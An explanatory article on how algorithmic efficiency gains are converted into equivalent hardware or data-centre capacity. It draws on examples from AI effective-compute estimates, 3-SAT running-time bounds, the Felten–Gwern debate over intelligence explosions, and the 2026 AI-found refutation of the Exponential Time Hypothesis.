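# How algorithmic gains are compared with growth in data-centre capacity

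## What it means to count an algorithm in data centres

An algorithm is a procedure for carrying out a calculation, and two algorithms that give the same answer can differ enormously in the number of operations they need. Suppose a data centre takes four months to finish a job, and its owner wants the answer in two. The owner could build a second data centre of the same size and split the work, or a programmer could find an algorithm that needs half as many operations. The new algorithm is equivalent to a second data centre for this job only, whereas a real second data centre could also run other jobs.

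Web companies do use faster software to reduce the number of servers they need. In Facebook's *HipHop for PHP*, an announcement from 2010, the engineer Haiping Zhao described software that rewrites a site's code from PHP, a convenient but slow programming language, into the much faster C++. It cut processor use on the company's web servers by about half on average, and Zhao wrote that "Less CPU means fewer servers". *The HipHop Compiler for PHP*, a technical paper on the same software, reports a larger effect, with code running about 5.5 times faster than on standard PHP engines and the number of servers falling by a factor of four to six. HipHop is more an engineering achievement than a new algorithm in the textbook sense, but its gains can be converted into servers in the same way. Such figures mean little until one knows what the old system was and what work it was doing, since the reported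 gains for this one piece of software range from a factor of about two to more than five.

### Operations, speed and problem size

Compute is the amount of calculation done or available. In AI it is usually counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each a single arithmetic step on numbers with a fractional part. Hardware speed is measured in FLOP per second. *AI Sovereignty* (2026), a model of national competition over AI, treats the amount of compute as a stock and the speed as a flow. A machine running at one petaFLOP (10¹⁵ operations) per second performs 86,400 petaFLOP in a day, one for each second.

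The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the largest AI training runs probably use more than 10²⁶ FLOP. A data centre that sustained 10¹⁹ FLOP per second would need 10⁷ seconds, or 116 days, for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, which is roughly the four months of the opening example. Because training time is the amount of work divided by the speed, an algorithm that halved the FLOP needed would shorten the run as much as a second data centre that doubled the FLOP per second.

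AI models use compute in training, which sets a model's internal numbers from examples, and in inference, which runs the trained model to get an answer. An algorithmic gain in one may not carry over to the other. Most of the literature measures training, where researchers can use scaling laws, which are fitted formulas for how a model's error falls as training compute rises.

For classic problems such as sorting, computer scientists describe the number of steps an algorithm takes as a function of the problem size, n, here the number of items in the list. The OpenDSA textbook chapter *Faster Computer, or Faster Algorithm?* compares a method that takes n² steps with one that takes n log n. For a list of 1,024 items, the slower method needs 1,048,576 steps and the faster one 10,240, about a hundred times fewer. The advantage is only about tenfold at 58 items, but more than fifty-thousand-fold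 at a million. The number of computers the better algorithm is worth therefore depends on the length of the list.

Machine learning problems have no obvious size, n. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) explain that this is because the solutions are approximate and nobody has a clear measure of how hard a problem such as recognising photographs is. They instead held performance constant and counted the operations that successive methods need to reach it.

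### The gain, and effective compute

The compute-equivalent gain, G, is how many times more compute the old method would need to match the new method's result:

G = (compute the old method needs) ÷ (compute the new method needs), for the same result

*Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) rates a method as twice as good if it reaches the same benchmark threshold with half the compute, so G is 2 for that method.

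*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term "compute-equivalent gain" as a common measure for improvements that developers add after the main training run, such as teaching a model to use a web browser. Davidson and colleagues start with a model trained on compute C and add the improvement. They then estimate C′, the training compute that a model without the improvement would need to perform as well. The gain is C′/C. For example, Toolformer, a language model with access to a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools, beat GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge and mathematics. GPT-3 was trained with about 20 times more compute, so the gain on those tests was more than about 20. This is only a lower bound, because nobody trained a model without tools that exactly matched Toolformer's performance.

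Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the compute-equivalent gain over a stated reference method. In the standard early example, from Hernandez and Brown, the compute used in the largest AI training runs grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018. Over the same years, the compute needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, fell by a factor of 25. Multiplying the two gives a 7.5-million-fold increase in effective compute.

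That product is an estimate of how much compute someone would have needed to reach the results of 2018 by scaling up the models of 2012, with more data and some tuning but no new ideas. Nobody could run that experiment, and Hernandez and Brown called the estimate more speculative than the rest of their paper. The 25 comes from a single image task, and multiplying it by the 300,000 means assuming that it also holds for the huge game-playing and language systems behind that figure. Hernandez and Brown suspected that the 25 was too low, partly because machine translation had improved about sixtyfold in three years.

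Some writers define effective compute in terms of inference. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) defines it as the research labour that AI systems supply when they run on a fixed stock of machines. This definition multiplies inference compute by an efficiency term, so a gain measured in training cannot simply be used as that term.

### Four steps from two methods to one piece of hardware

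Every comparison of this kind, whether it concerns sorting or AI, goes through the same steps:

1. Fix the result that both methods must match.
2. Fix the scale at which they must match it, meaning the problem size or, for AI, the amount of training compute.
3. Measure what each method costs at that point, in the same unit.
4. Divide the old cost by the new, and convert the ratio into hardware.

Holding the result constant is easy for sorting, since a list is either in order or it isn't. A language model's performance is a matter of degree, so somebody has to choose a test and a passing score, and that choice can affect the estimated gain more than anything else. Davidson and colleagues estimated that InstructGPT, a model further trained on examples of people following instructions, had a gain above 3,900 at following instructions and no gain on many other language tests. They caution that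 a gain of 5 on one benchmark may not be equivalent to five times the compute overall, because extra training compute tends to improve performance on all kinds of tasks.

The result depends on the passing score as well as the test. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* points out that a low passing score makes better algorithms look unimportant, because early models can reach it with modestly more compute. A high one gives algorithms nearly all the credit. Even a tiny change in the passing score can affect the result. The AlexNet in Hernandez and Brown's study had reached 78.8% accuracy after 62 passes through its training data and finished at 79.1% after 90. If the original AlexNet's training had stopped at 62 passes, they would have reported a 30-fold gain by 2019 instead of a 44-fold one.

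*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) treats the gain from a new method as a function of scale, f(C). The new method needs only C/f(C) compute to match what the old one achieves with compute C. A statement like "ten times more efficient" therefore gives the value of f at one particular C, and is incomplete unless that C is also given.

The measured gain can also depend on whether performance or compute is held fixed. Hernandez and Brown fixed performance at an old result and looked for the newer method that reached it with the least compute. Davidson and colleagues fixed the compute, measured how much better the new method performed, and asked how much compute the old method would need to match it. Both procedures divide the old method's compute by the new method's, but Davidson's ratio applies at a higher level of performance, where the old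 method needs more compute. The two ratios are certain to agree only if the improvement reduces the compute needed by the same factor at every level of capability, which shifts the curve of capability against compute sideways and leaves it parallel to the old one. An essay in the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI uses this picture to explain effective compute, but warns that it is oversimplified because an innovation may also change the curve's slope.

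The measured gain also depends on whether it is counted in operations or dollars. Hernandez and Brown multiplied the operations per image by the number of images in a pass and the number of passes, which isolates the effect of the algorithm. They found that the FLOP needed to match the accuracy of ResNet-50, a later image classifier, fell tenfold, whereas entrants in a public contest cut the dollar cost of the same accuracy by a factor of 184. The fall in dollar cost also reflects better chips, cheaper cloud rental and fuller use of each processor. Treating 184 as the algorithmic gain and multiplying it by the improvement in hardware would therefore count the hardware improvement twice.

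Counts of algorithmic gains leave out some of the compute involved. In distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, and researchers usually count only the small model's training. Epoch AI notes in its essay that this inflates the measured gain, because the saving depended on the larger model's compute. Other methods use less compute in training but more in inference. A few of the improvements that Davidson and colleagues surveyed made the model at least a hundred times as expensive to run.

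Converting an algorithmic gain into chips, megawatts or construction time is the last step, and it takes more than the ratio. It also depends on the job's share of the data centre's load. If the job accounts for a fifth of the load, halving its operations frees a tenth of the total. Doubling the machines is also not always equivalent to halving the work, because extra machines help with calculations that can run side by side but do little for steps that must follow one another. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, lists this among the factors that the concept of effective compute leaves out. If an algorithm removes half of the steps in a sequential calculation, there may be no number of extra servers that would achieve the same gain.

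### Three things to do with a gain

The owner of the data centre in the opening example wanted the same result in less time. The saving can also be in machines, power or money. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) call this the access effect, because more people can afford a given result as its price falls. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021, because algorithms improved and hardware became cheaper.

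People often use a faster program to solve larger problems rather than to finish sooner. OpenDSA makes this point about faster computers, but it also applies to faster programs. If a program becomes ten times faster, someone who used to sort 10,000 records over lunch starts sorting 100,000 in the same time. How much larger the problem can get depends on how running time grows with its size, n. If running time is proportional to n, the problem can be ten times as large. If it is proportional to n², the problem can be about 3.16 times as large (the square root of ten). If running time doubles with every unit added to n, n can increase by only about three, whatever it was before.

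When a method becomes twice as efficient, an AI developer usually trains a more capable model for the same money rather than halving its budget. Pilz and colleagues call this the performance effect. Sometimes a new model both takes less compute to train and performs better. According to Bengio and colleagues, GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5 and outperforms it on a range of benchmarks.

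These uses are not always interchangeable, even when the ratio is the same. Distillation is the clearest example. It can reproduce an existing model's abilities with a small fraction of the compute, but it does not let a developer whose largest model used 10²⁵ FLOP surpass that model by using another 10²⁵ FLOP. *GATE* raises the same reservation about effective compute in general, because the concept does not distinguish between reducing the compute needed for old capabilities and making new ones possible.

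### Who makes the comparison

Expressing algorithmic gains as data-centre capacity is most directly useful to people who plan computing capacity. Meta (2026) reports that a programme to find waste in its own software has saved hundreds of megawatts of power. Because more than three billion people use Meta's services, a slowdown of 0.1% can significantly increase electricity use, and the company's monitoring tool looks for slowdowns as small as 0.005%. These figures are more reliable than most because the old and new code do the same work on the same fleet of servers.

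AI forecasters want a single quantity, effective compute, that covers both more hardware and better ideas. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that effective training compute grows more than tenfold a year, and *GATE* reports that major AI laboratories use the concept in strategic planning. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the training compute that a given capability requires. For example, algorithmic progress had cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by a factor of 700 by 2026. Training time can stand in for compute here only if the hardware stays the same.

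The comparison perhaps matters most to people judging what a limit on hardware would achieve. If a rule applies to training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, a tenfold algorithmic gain lets a developer just under that threshold build a model that would once have taken about 10²⁷ FLOP. Regulators could write the rule in effective compute instead, but *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) explains that effective compute is a relative measure, requires an agreed performance reference, and is harder to measure than a count of operations. Pilz and colleagues conclude that overseeing the largest users of compute can address the most severe risks, at least for a time, because those users tend to reach new capabilities first and others follow as costs fall.

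A stricter limit would keep the total stock of hardware fixed. Tadepalli models this case, as do Cunningham and colleagues, to ask whether AI systems that improve their own software could keep progress accelerating without new chips. Any answer from the historical record depends heavily on whether past algorithmic gains would have been as large if hardware had not been growing at the same time.

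## What a better exponential base buys, and what more machines buy

Some problems become so much harder as they grow that even a very large data centre can solve only small instances. Satisfiability is the standard example. Given a logical formula with n true-or-false variables, the task is to find values that make the whole formula true. There are 2^n ways to choose the values, so a program that tries them all takes about 2^n steps, and every extra variable doubles the work. The University of British Columbia course page *Understanding Time Complexity* reproduces a table of running times from a 1979 textbook by Michael Garey and David Johnson. At a million steps a second, 2^n steps take one second when n is 20, 12.7 days when n is 40 and 366 centuries when n is 60.

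Faster algorithms skip most of the combinations and finish in about c^n steps, where the running-time base c is smaller than 2. Simple algebra gives the amount of extra hardware that would match the gain from lowering c.

### Three results for running time c^n

Suppose the hardware can carry out B steps in the time available. The largest solvable size is the n at which c^n equals B:

n = ln B ÷ ln c

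Now give the same program K times the hardware. The new size n′ satisfies c^n′ = K × c^n, and taking logarithms gives

n′ = n + ln K ÷ ln c

Extra machines therefore add a fixed number to n, however large n already was.

If the hardware stays the same and a new algorithm lowers the base from a to b, the new size satisfies b^n′ = a^n, so

n′ = n × (ln a ÷ ln b)

Lowering the base of an exponential running time multiplies the size of the problems that can be solved in a given time, while adding hardware only adds to that size. *Exact Algorithms* (Spoerhase, van Dijk and colleagues, 2020), a lecture for students at Würzburg, derives both results.

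At a given size, the compute-equivalent gain of the new algorithm is

G = a^n ÷ b^n = (a/b)^n

This ratio grows exponentially with n. Going from base 2 to base 1.9 gives a ratio of 13 at n = 50 and 169 at n = 100, because doubling n squares the ratio.

A lower base also makes each machine more useful. Ten times the hardware adds 3.3 to the largest solvable n at base 2, but 24 at base 1.1. A table in UC Irvine's *Graph algorithms*, a set of lecture notes, lists the largest solvable n for a computer that performs about a billion operations per second. Running it for over six months instead of one second allows about 17 million times as many operations. This raises the largest n from 30 to 54 at base 2 and from 218 to 392 at base 1.1, an increase of 80% in both cases. In general, K times the hardware raises n by the fraction ln K ÷ ln B, where B is the original budget of steps, whatever the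 base. The next tenfold expansion therefore gives a smaller percentage increase when the budget is already large.

### The contrast with polynomial running times

Many everyday calculations take about n^d steps for some fixed power d. Here K times the hardware gives (n′)^d = K × n^d, so

n′ = K^(1/d) × n

Faster hardware now multiplies the size of problem that can be solved. Garey and Johnson compare the two kinds of growth in a second table, which gives the size of the largest problem that a faster computer can solve in an hour. In the version below, n is the largest size that the original computer could solve in that time.

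| Running time | 100 times the hardware | 1,000 times the hardware |
|---|---|---|
| n | 100 × n | 1,000 × n |
| n² | 10 × n | 31.6 × n |
| n³ | 4.64 × n | 10 × n |
| n⁵ | 2.5 × n | 3.98 × n |
| 2^n | n + 6.64 | n + 9.97 |
| 3^n | n + 4.19 | n + 6.29 |

(UBC's copy prints 4.46 in the n³ row, but the cube root of 100 is 4.64.)

The gain from a better algorithm also grows with problem size in the polynomial case, but more slowly. Replacing an n³ method with an n² method gives an n-fold gain, so doubling the problem size doubles the gain.

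### A year of one data centre

If each step of the algorithm counts as one operation, a data centre that performs 3 × 10²⁰ useful operations per second completes 10²⁸ steps in 386 days. The largest AI training runs have probably passed 10²⁶ operations, which is a hundredth as many. Trying out combinations of values splits easily among machines, so ten such data centres would do this job about ten times as fast as one.

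| Hardware | Base | Largest n |
|---|---|---|
| One data centre | 2 | 93.0 |
| Ten data centres | 2 | 96.3 |
| One data centre | 1.9 | 100.4 |
| Ten data centres | 1.9 | 104.0 |

A 5% cut in the base raises n more than adding nine data centres does. The question of how many data centres the new algorithm is equivalent to has at least two answers.

Suppose the owner keeps the problem at 93 variables, which takes the old algorithm a year to solve. The new algorithm needs about 1.9^93 steps and finishes in a little over three days. The owner would need 118 data centres to finish as quickly with the old algorithm, so G is 118 at the old size.

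Suppose instead that the owner keeps the year and moves up to the largest problem that the new algorithm can solve, with n at 100.4. For the old algorithm to solve that problem within a year, the owner would need 173 data centres. (At exactly 100 variables the ratio is 169; the 173 belongs to the unrounded size.)

Both figures are correct. They differ because G is (a/b)^n and n has changed. With a budget of B steps, the two gains are

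- at the old size, B^(1 − ln b ÷ ln a)
- at the new size, B^(ln a ÷ ln b − 1)

and the gain at the new size is always the larger. Both rise with the budget. With 10²⁰ steps instead of 10²⁸, the same improvement from base 2 to base 1.9 is worth about 30 times the hardware at the old size and 40 at the new one. In the notation that Gundlach and colleagues use for AI methods, the gain from this change of base is f(C) = C^0.074, and some gains in AI vary with scale too.

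Which figure to quote depends on what the owner would otherwise have done. If the owner mainly wants to solve the 93-variable problem sooner, 118 is the right comparison. Reaching 100 variables by construction alone would take 173 data centres, but hardly anyone would build 172 more to get there from 93, so 173 probably overstates what the algorithm is worth to its owner.

### The proved bases for 3-SAT

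The drop from 2 to 1.9 is an invented example. A real one is 3-SAT, for which researchers have spent four decades lowering the base. 3-SAT is a form of satisfiability in which the formula is a list of conditions, called clauses, that each involve at most three variables. The resulting running times are worst-case bounds, meaning they hold for every formula with n variables.

Two methods account for most of the modern progress. Uwe Schöning's 1999 method starts with random values for all the variables. While some clause is false, it flips one of that clause's variables, and after a while it restarts with new random values. It takes about (4/3)^n steps, so its base is 1.334, rounded up.

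The other method, PPSZ, is named after its inventors, Paturi, Pudlák, Saks and Zane. It goes through the variables in random order. If a small set of clauses already implies a variable's value, PPSZ uses that value, and otherwise it tosses a coin. Each coin toss avoided doubles the run's chance of success. Jiang and Cai (2026), in *A Better Analysis For PPSZ For 3-SAT*, explain how this leads to a base. When a formula has only one solution, the classical analysis shows that each variable is set without a coin toss with a probability approaching 2 − 2 ln 2, or about 0.614. A run then needs about 0.386n tosses, which all come out right with probability at least about 2^(−0.386n), so about 2^(0.386n) = 1.307^n runs are enough to find the solution.

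Formulas with many solutions were harder to analyse, and the proved bases for them stayed higher for more than a decade. Hertli closed the gap in *3-SAT Faster and Simpler* (2011) by proving a bound of 1.30704^n for all 3-SAT formulas with a slightly modified PPSZ. He rounds the base up to 1.308 in his summary.

With 10²⁸ steps, lowering the base from 1.334 to 1.308 raises n from about 224 to 240. Achieving the same speedup with the old base would take about 82 times the hardware at n = 224 and 113 times at n = 240. These figures are very sensitive to rounding, because the calculation raises any error in the base to a power above 200. With the more precise bases 4/3 and 1.30704, the first figure becomes 87.

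Earlier improvements were far larger. *Chain, Generalization of Covering Code, and Deterministic Algorithm for k-SAT* (Liu, 2018) traces the history back to a bound of 1.619^n from 1985, and Hertli lists the steps between Schöning's result and his own. The last column of the table below gives each method's compute-equivalent gain over the one in the row above, at the problem size the earlier method could reach.

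| Year | Method | Base | Largest n with 10²⁸ steps | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | Trying every combination | 2 | 93 | – |
| 1985 | Branching | 1.619 | 133 | 340 million |
| 1999 | Branching | 1.505 | 157 | 17,500 |
| 1999 | Schöning's random walk | 1.3334 | 224 | 200 million |
| 2011 | Random walk combined with PPSZ | 1.32065 | 231 | 8.5 |
| 2011 | Modified PPSZ | 1.30704 | 240 | 11 |

The branching algorithms in the table are deterministic and always give the right answer. Schöning's method and PPSZ are randomised. They never report a false solution, but they have a small probability of missing a real one, and more runs can make that probability as small as the user likes. Liu's own algorithm is deterministic and has a base of 1.32793, enough for 227 variables. At that size, using PPSZ and accepting the small risk of a miss gains as much as having about 37 data centres.

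Since 2011 the base for general 3-SAT has hardly changed. For formulas with a single solution, Scheder's *PPSZ is better than you think* lowered it from the classical 1.3070319 to 1.306973. In July 2026 Jiang and Cai lowered the single-solution base to 1.306969598 and the general one from 1.307031594 to 1.307031578. In the example of a year-long run, the change in the general base amounts to less than two minutes. The algorithm itself runs no faster, because Jiang and Cai left it unchanged and proved a tighter bound on its running time. Their bounds are still the best proved for any formula a computer could store. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) estimates that the algorithms that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 have better bounds only beyond about 2^(8.6 billion) variables.

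### What the base leaves out

All these conversions ignore polynomial factors. A running time of 2^n × n² counts as 2^n, and theorists write O*(2^n) to show that they have dropped the polynomial. Fomin and Kratsch (2010), in *Exact Exponential Algorithms*, justify this by the speed of exponential growth. For large enough n, any polynomial multiplied by (√2)^n lies between 1.4142135^n and 1.4142136^n, so the polynomial has less effect than a change in the seventh decimal place of the base.

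The polynomial factor matters much more at the sizes a data centre can reach. Fomin and Kratsch describe the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour through n cities. Checking every tour takes at least n! steps (n × (n − 1) × … × 1), so 10²⁸ steps are enough for at most 26 cities. An algorithm from the 1960s takes about n² × 2^n steps by storing the best partial route for every subset of the cities. With the same 10²⁸ steps, it can handle 80 cities, compared with 93 if the n² factor is ignored.

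The method would not solve 80 cities in practice either, because it has to store on the order of 2^n partial results for n cities. For 80, that is about 10²⁴ numbers, more than any data centre could hold. Reducing the number of operations is equivalent to having more hardware only if the new method also fits in memory.

For PPSZ, a single run takes n^O(w) steps, where w is the number of clauses the program may combine to work out a variable's value. The proofs require w to be a large constant, so this polynomial can be enormous. The 82-fold gain compares two guarantees without their polynomial factors, so it does not predict actual running times.

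Even the meaning of n is partly a convention. Fomin and Kratsch note that researchers usually measure a logical formula by its number of variables, although its clauses also contribute to its length. What "three more units of n" means depends on that choice.

### Felten's argument from chess

The hardware formula seems to imply that if the problems that matter are exponentially hard, ten times the computing power makes almost no difference, and a far more intelligent machine might achieve little more than its predecessor. The computer scientist Ed Felten argued along these lines in January 2018 on the blog of Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP). He was responding to the mathematician I. J. Good, who had written that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow.

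Felten's evidence comes from chess, where a player rated 100 Elo points above an opponent is expected to score 64% of the points in their games. The ratings of the best chess programs rose in a nearly straight line for more than 30 years, while the speed of computers and the performance of chess algorithms both grew exponentially. So exponential growth in the inputs produced linear growth in skill, just as exponential growth in computing power produces linear growth in the largest solvable n when the running time is c^n.

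Felten then asks what would happen if designing machines were like chess. Suppose that intelligence, I, grows at a rate proportional to its own logarithm:

dI/dT ∝ log I

Intelligence at time T is then roughly proportional to T log T, which grows only slightly faster than a straight line. If the rate were proportional to I itself, growth would be exponential. The dispute is largely about which equation is closer to the truth, and Felten acknowledges that thirty years of chess ratings cannot settle this for machine design. He finds diminishing returns "very plausible" based on his background in complexity theory, and he puts the burden of proof on those who predict an explosion. Thorstad later made a similar philosophical case in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, arguing that the hypothesis rests on growth assumptions without enough support.

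*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) finds a similar pattern of inputs in chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration, where computing power has grown by between 38% and 145% a year since 1990. It attributes half or more of all the improvement in these fields to computing power, together with the changes in algorithms needed to use it. This fits well with Felten's claim that progress takes exponentially growing inputs, but it could equally be evidence that the extra computing power was worth having.

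The argument's weak point is the inference that linear gains are small. Readers of Felten's post objected that an Elo rating is itself a kind of logarithm, and he replied in Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018). He agreed that exponentiating every rating gives a scale, which he called ExpElo, that predicts exactly the same results and on which chess programs improve exponentially. Any measure that grows linearly can be converted in the same way. He still preferred Elo as the more natural scale, partly because chess officials chose it and divide players into classes 200 points wide.

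That is a reasonable view about chess ratings, but it does not establish how much a rating point matters. Felten puts the historical pace at about 50 points a year. By the Elo formula, a program improving at that pace scores 57% against last year's version and almost 99% against the version from fifteen years before, so a linear rise in rating leaves the older program hardly able to compete. The choice of scale also affects the T log T result, because Felten's equation uses the same number to measure a machine's intelligence and to determine how quickly it can improve.

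In Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 4*, Felten gives an example in which steady progress has sudden effects. He considers tasks such as image recognition, where the error rate of AI systems falls exponentially while people's error rate stays constant. AI adds no value while people are still better at the task. Once it overtakes them, most of the benefit arrives within a short time, then levels off as errors approach zero. Felten presents this as a limit on what AI can contribute, and it is one for a single isolated task. But he concedes that better performance on one task might make other tasks possible, an effect his model leaves out.

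### Gwern's replies

Gwern's essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* gives the most detailed answer to arguments of this type. It responds to the writer Ramez Naam and the technologist Nathan Myhrvold, but their reasoning is close enough to Felten's that the objections apply to him too. Gwern breaks the argument into four steps: intelligent agents mostly face problems in very hard classes; the best agent can therefore solve only slightly larger problems than the others; slightly larger problems bring slightly larger rewards; and slightly larger rewards have small long-term consequences. He considers every step questionable or false.

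Gwern's reply to the claim about hard problems is the most persuasive. Exponential bounds such as those for 3-SAT apply to exact solutions of the worst possible instances, which people seldom need. Companies plan deliveries with very good routes that may not be optimal, and engineers check software with satisfiability solvers every day. Gwern mentions a planning problem that a solver handled after it was translated into satisfiability form with 926,857 variables. Under the worst-case bound for 3-SAT, an entire data centre could handle only about 240 variables in a year. For the travelling salesman problem, researchers have found the exact optimum for 85,900 cities, and a tour of 1,904,711 places around the world that is within 0.0474% of the optimum.

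According to *A measurement-driven quantum algorithm for SAT* (2025), modern satisfiability solvers deal efficiently with large structured problems from many applications, but why they do so much better than their exponential worst case remains poorly understood. UC Irvine's notes put the bases measured in experiments at around 1.05 to 1.1, compared with 1.2 to 1.5 for typical fast worst-case bounds. At base 1.05, ten times the hardware adds 47 to n, so the worst-case formula is a poor guide to what hardware can achieve on ordinary problems. Whether designing a better AI system is an ordinary problem in this sense is an open question, and Felten could fairly say that the solvers' success does not answer it.

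Gwern also points out that complexity theory ignores constant factors, that careful programming and specialised chips can speed up a calculation by several orders of magnitude, and that a powerful agent can acquire more machines. This is a good answer to Naam, who reasoned that if designing intelligence takes N² work, an AI twice as intelligent as its makers could design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself. The 70% is √2 ÷ 2, the polynomial formula with K = 2 and d = 2. Gwern notes that the AI could copy itself and get 100%, and that Naam's argument assumes the AI's resources never grow. But where the running time is c^n, this is the weakest of Gwern's replies, because at base 2 a millionfold increase in hardware adds only 20 to n, and doubling n from 93 to 186 would take about 10²⁸ data centres.

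Gwern's argument that small advantages can bring large rewards does not depend on running times. A runner wins by a fraction of a second, and an investor with an edge of 1% a year can make a fortune. A shipping company that removes the last 1 or 2% of waste from its routes gains a great deal if its profit margin is only a few per cent. Advantages also accumulate. Gwern compares Magnus Carlsen at his peak rating of about 2882 with Komodo, a chess program that he puts at 3358. With that difference, Komodo should win about 94% of single games and, ignoring draws, 99.8% of five-game matches. These examples all come from contests, where it matters to be slightly better than a rival. An agent trying to solve a fixed problem, such as a formula with 120 variables at base 2, gains nothing from being slightly better than others who also cannot solve it.

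Both sides mostly discuss intelligence as though it were extra hardware. A more intelligent researcher, human or machine, might instead find an algorithm with a lower base, which would multiply the solvable size. For 3-SAT, improvements up to 1999 raised n from 93 to 224 on the same hardware. Reaching 224 at base 2 would have required about 10³⁹ data centres. Later progress on 3-SAT gives Felten some support, because the two steps of 2011 were equivalent to multiplying the hardware by 8.5 and 11, and fifteen more years of work on the proved base for general formulas yielded almost nothing.

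## When a better bound is not a faster program

A running-time bound describes how the number of steps grows with the size of the input, and it normally leaves out any fixed factor in front, called the constant. For example, if an old sorting method takes n² steps and a new one takes 100 × n log₂ n, because each comparison involves more bookkeeping, the new method's constant is 100. For a list of 500 items, the new method takes 1.8 times as long as the old one. The two take the same time at 996 items, which is the crossover size, above which the new method is faster. For a million items, it is about 500 times faster.

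If the crossover size is larger than any problem people have, the new algorithm saves no hardware, however good its bound. The blog post *galactic algorithms* (2010) gave such methods their name. A galactic algorithm performs wonderfully as n grows without limit, but nobody uses it to compute anything. In October 2026, AI systems found an extreme example for satisfiability.

### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

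Four decades of work on 3-SAT lowered the base of the proved exponential running time from 2 to about 1.307. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed a limit to such progress. Their Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) states that, for some δ > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs about 2^(δn) steps in the worst case. The base would then never fall below 2^δ, which is greater than 1. Hundreds of papers assumed the hypothesis to argue that other problems are hard too.

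Models at two companies independently refuted the exponential time hypothesis (ETH). According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October, using 14 million output tokens and no human input. OpenAI announced its own proof on 26 October. Both proofs have versions written for Lean, a program that checks proofs line by line. People soon found simpler arguments. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) describes an 18-page proof that Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass developed with extensive help from ChatGPT.

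OpenAI's algorithm handles k-SAT, in which each clause has at most k variables, for any fixed k. It even counts the solutions. Apart from a polynomial factor, its running time is

2^O(n log log n / √log n)

The O in the bound stands for an unspecified constant. If the constant is 1 and the logarithms are to base 2, the exponent at n = 2^256 is n × 8/16, so the running time is (√2)^n, or about 1.414^n. At n = 2^65,536 the exponent is n × 16/256 and the base is 1.044. The base therefore approaches 1, which the hypothesis ruled out, but it does so very slowly.

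### How the counting works

OpenAI's preprint contains two algorithms. The bound above comes from the one in an appendix, and the one in the main text has a slightly weaker bound. Dias and Lima (2026), in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, explain the main-text algorithm with a formula small enough to check by hand. It has three variables and two clauses, "x₁ or x₂" and "x₂ or x₃", and five of the eight possible assignments satisfy it.

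Counting solutions takes much less computation when a formula splits into parts that share no variables, because a program can count the solutions of each part and multiply the results. If a formula with 100 variables splits into two parts of 50 variables each, counting takes 2 × 2^50 trials instead of 2^100. The small formula does not split, because both clauses contain x₂.

The algorithm therefore changes the formula gradually, replacing x₂ in the second clause with the blend (1 − T) × x₂ + T × x₃, where T is an adjustable number. The formula is unchanged at T = 0, but by T = 1 the second clause has become "x₃ or x₃" and no longer shares a variable with the first. The first clause then has three solutions and the second has one, so the total is 3 × 1 = 3. Between these two values of T, the total follows the straight line 5 − 2T. The algorithm computes the line's height (3) and slope (−2)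 at T = 1, then follows it back to T = 0 to get 5, the correct count.

With many variables, the line becomes a curve of high degree, and reconstructing it takes many values of T, or many rates of change at each value. A tangled formula also never splits completely, so the algorithm lets groups of variables share a few summaries, such as how many variables in a group are true, and tries every combination of the summaries' values. Using smaller groups requires more summaries, and using fewer values of T requires more rates of change at each. OpenAI's construction keeps all this work below 2^n steps, but only when n is enormous.

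### Where the crossover lies

Let L be log₂ n and C the hidden constant. Leaving out polynomial factors, the new bound is lower than 2^n when

C × log₂ L < √L

With C = 1, the two sides are equal at L = 16, so the new bound is better above n = 2^16, or 65,536. It beats the best proved 3-SAT algorithm, which takes about 2^(0.386n) steps, only if it meets the stricter condition C × log₂ L < 0.386 × √L.

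| Hidden constant C | Beats 2^n above | Beats 1.307^n above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | n = 65,536 | n ≈ 10^168 |
| 2 | n ≈ 10^77 | n ≈ 10^1,140 |
| 10 | n ≈ 10^6,200 | n ≈ 10^63,000 |

In the sorting example, a constant ten times as large would raise the crossover from about 1,000 items to about 14,000. Here it would raise the crossover from 65,536 to a number with 6,200 digits. √log n has to outweigh the constant, and making √log n ten times as large requires raising n to the hundredth power.

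The crossover with 2^n also depends on the base of the logarithms, which the O notation hides. Dias and Lima use natural logarithms, as OpenAI's preprint does, and find that with a constant of 10 the crossover is at about 10^3,517.

These constants are only illustrations. Dias and Lima traced the real constant through the proof of OpenAI's appendix method, for typical hard formulas with 4.26 clauses per variable. When the number of clauses per variable is bounded, the bound simplifies to 2^(Cn/√ln n), and for these formulas C is about 600,000. The guaranteed running time therefore stays above 2^n until log₂ n exceeds 530 billion, at which point the number of variables would take 530 billion binary digits to write down.

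Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, asked at what size the algorithm stops being an exhaustive search. The appendix method tries every combination on any input with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses, and the main-text method does so below about 2^(10^10) variables. These thresholds are compatible with the larger one from Dias and Lima. Above 2^131,071, the appendix method starts to use a cleverer approach, but the proof does not yet guarantee that this is faster.

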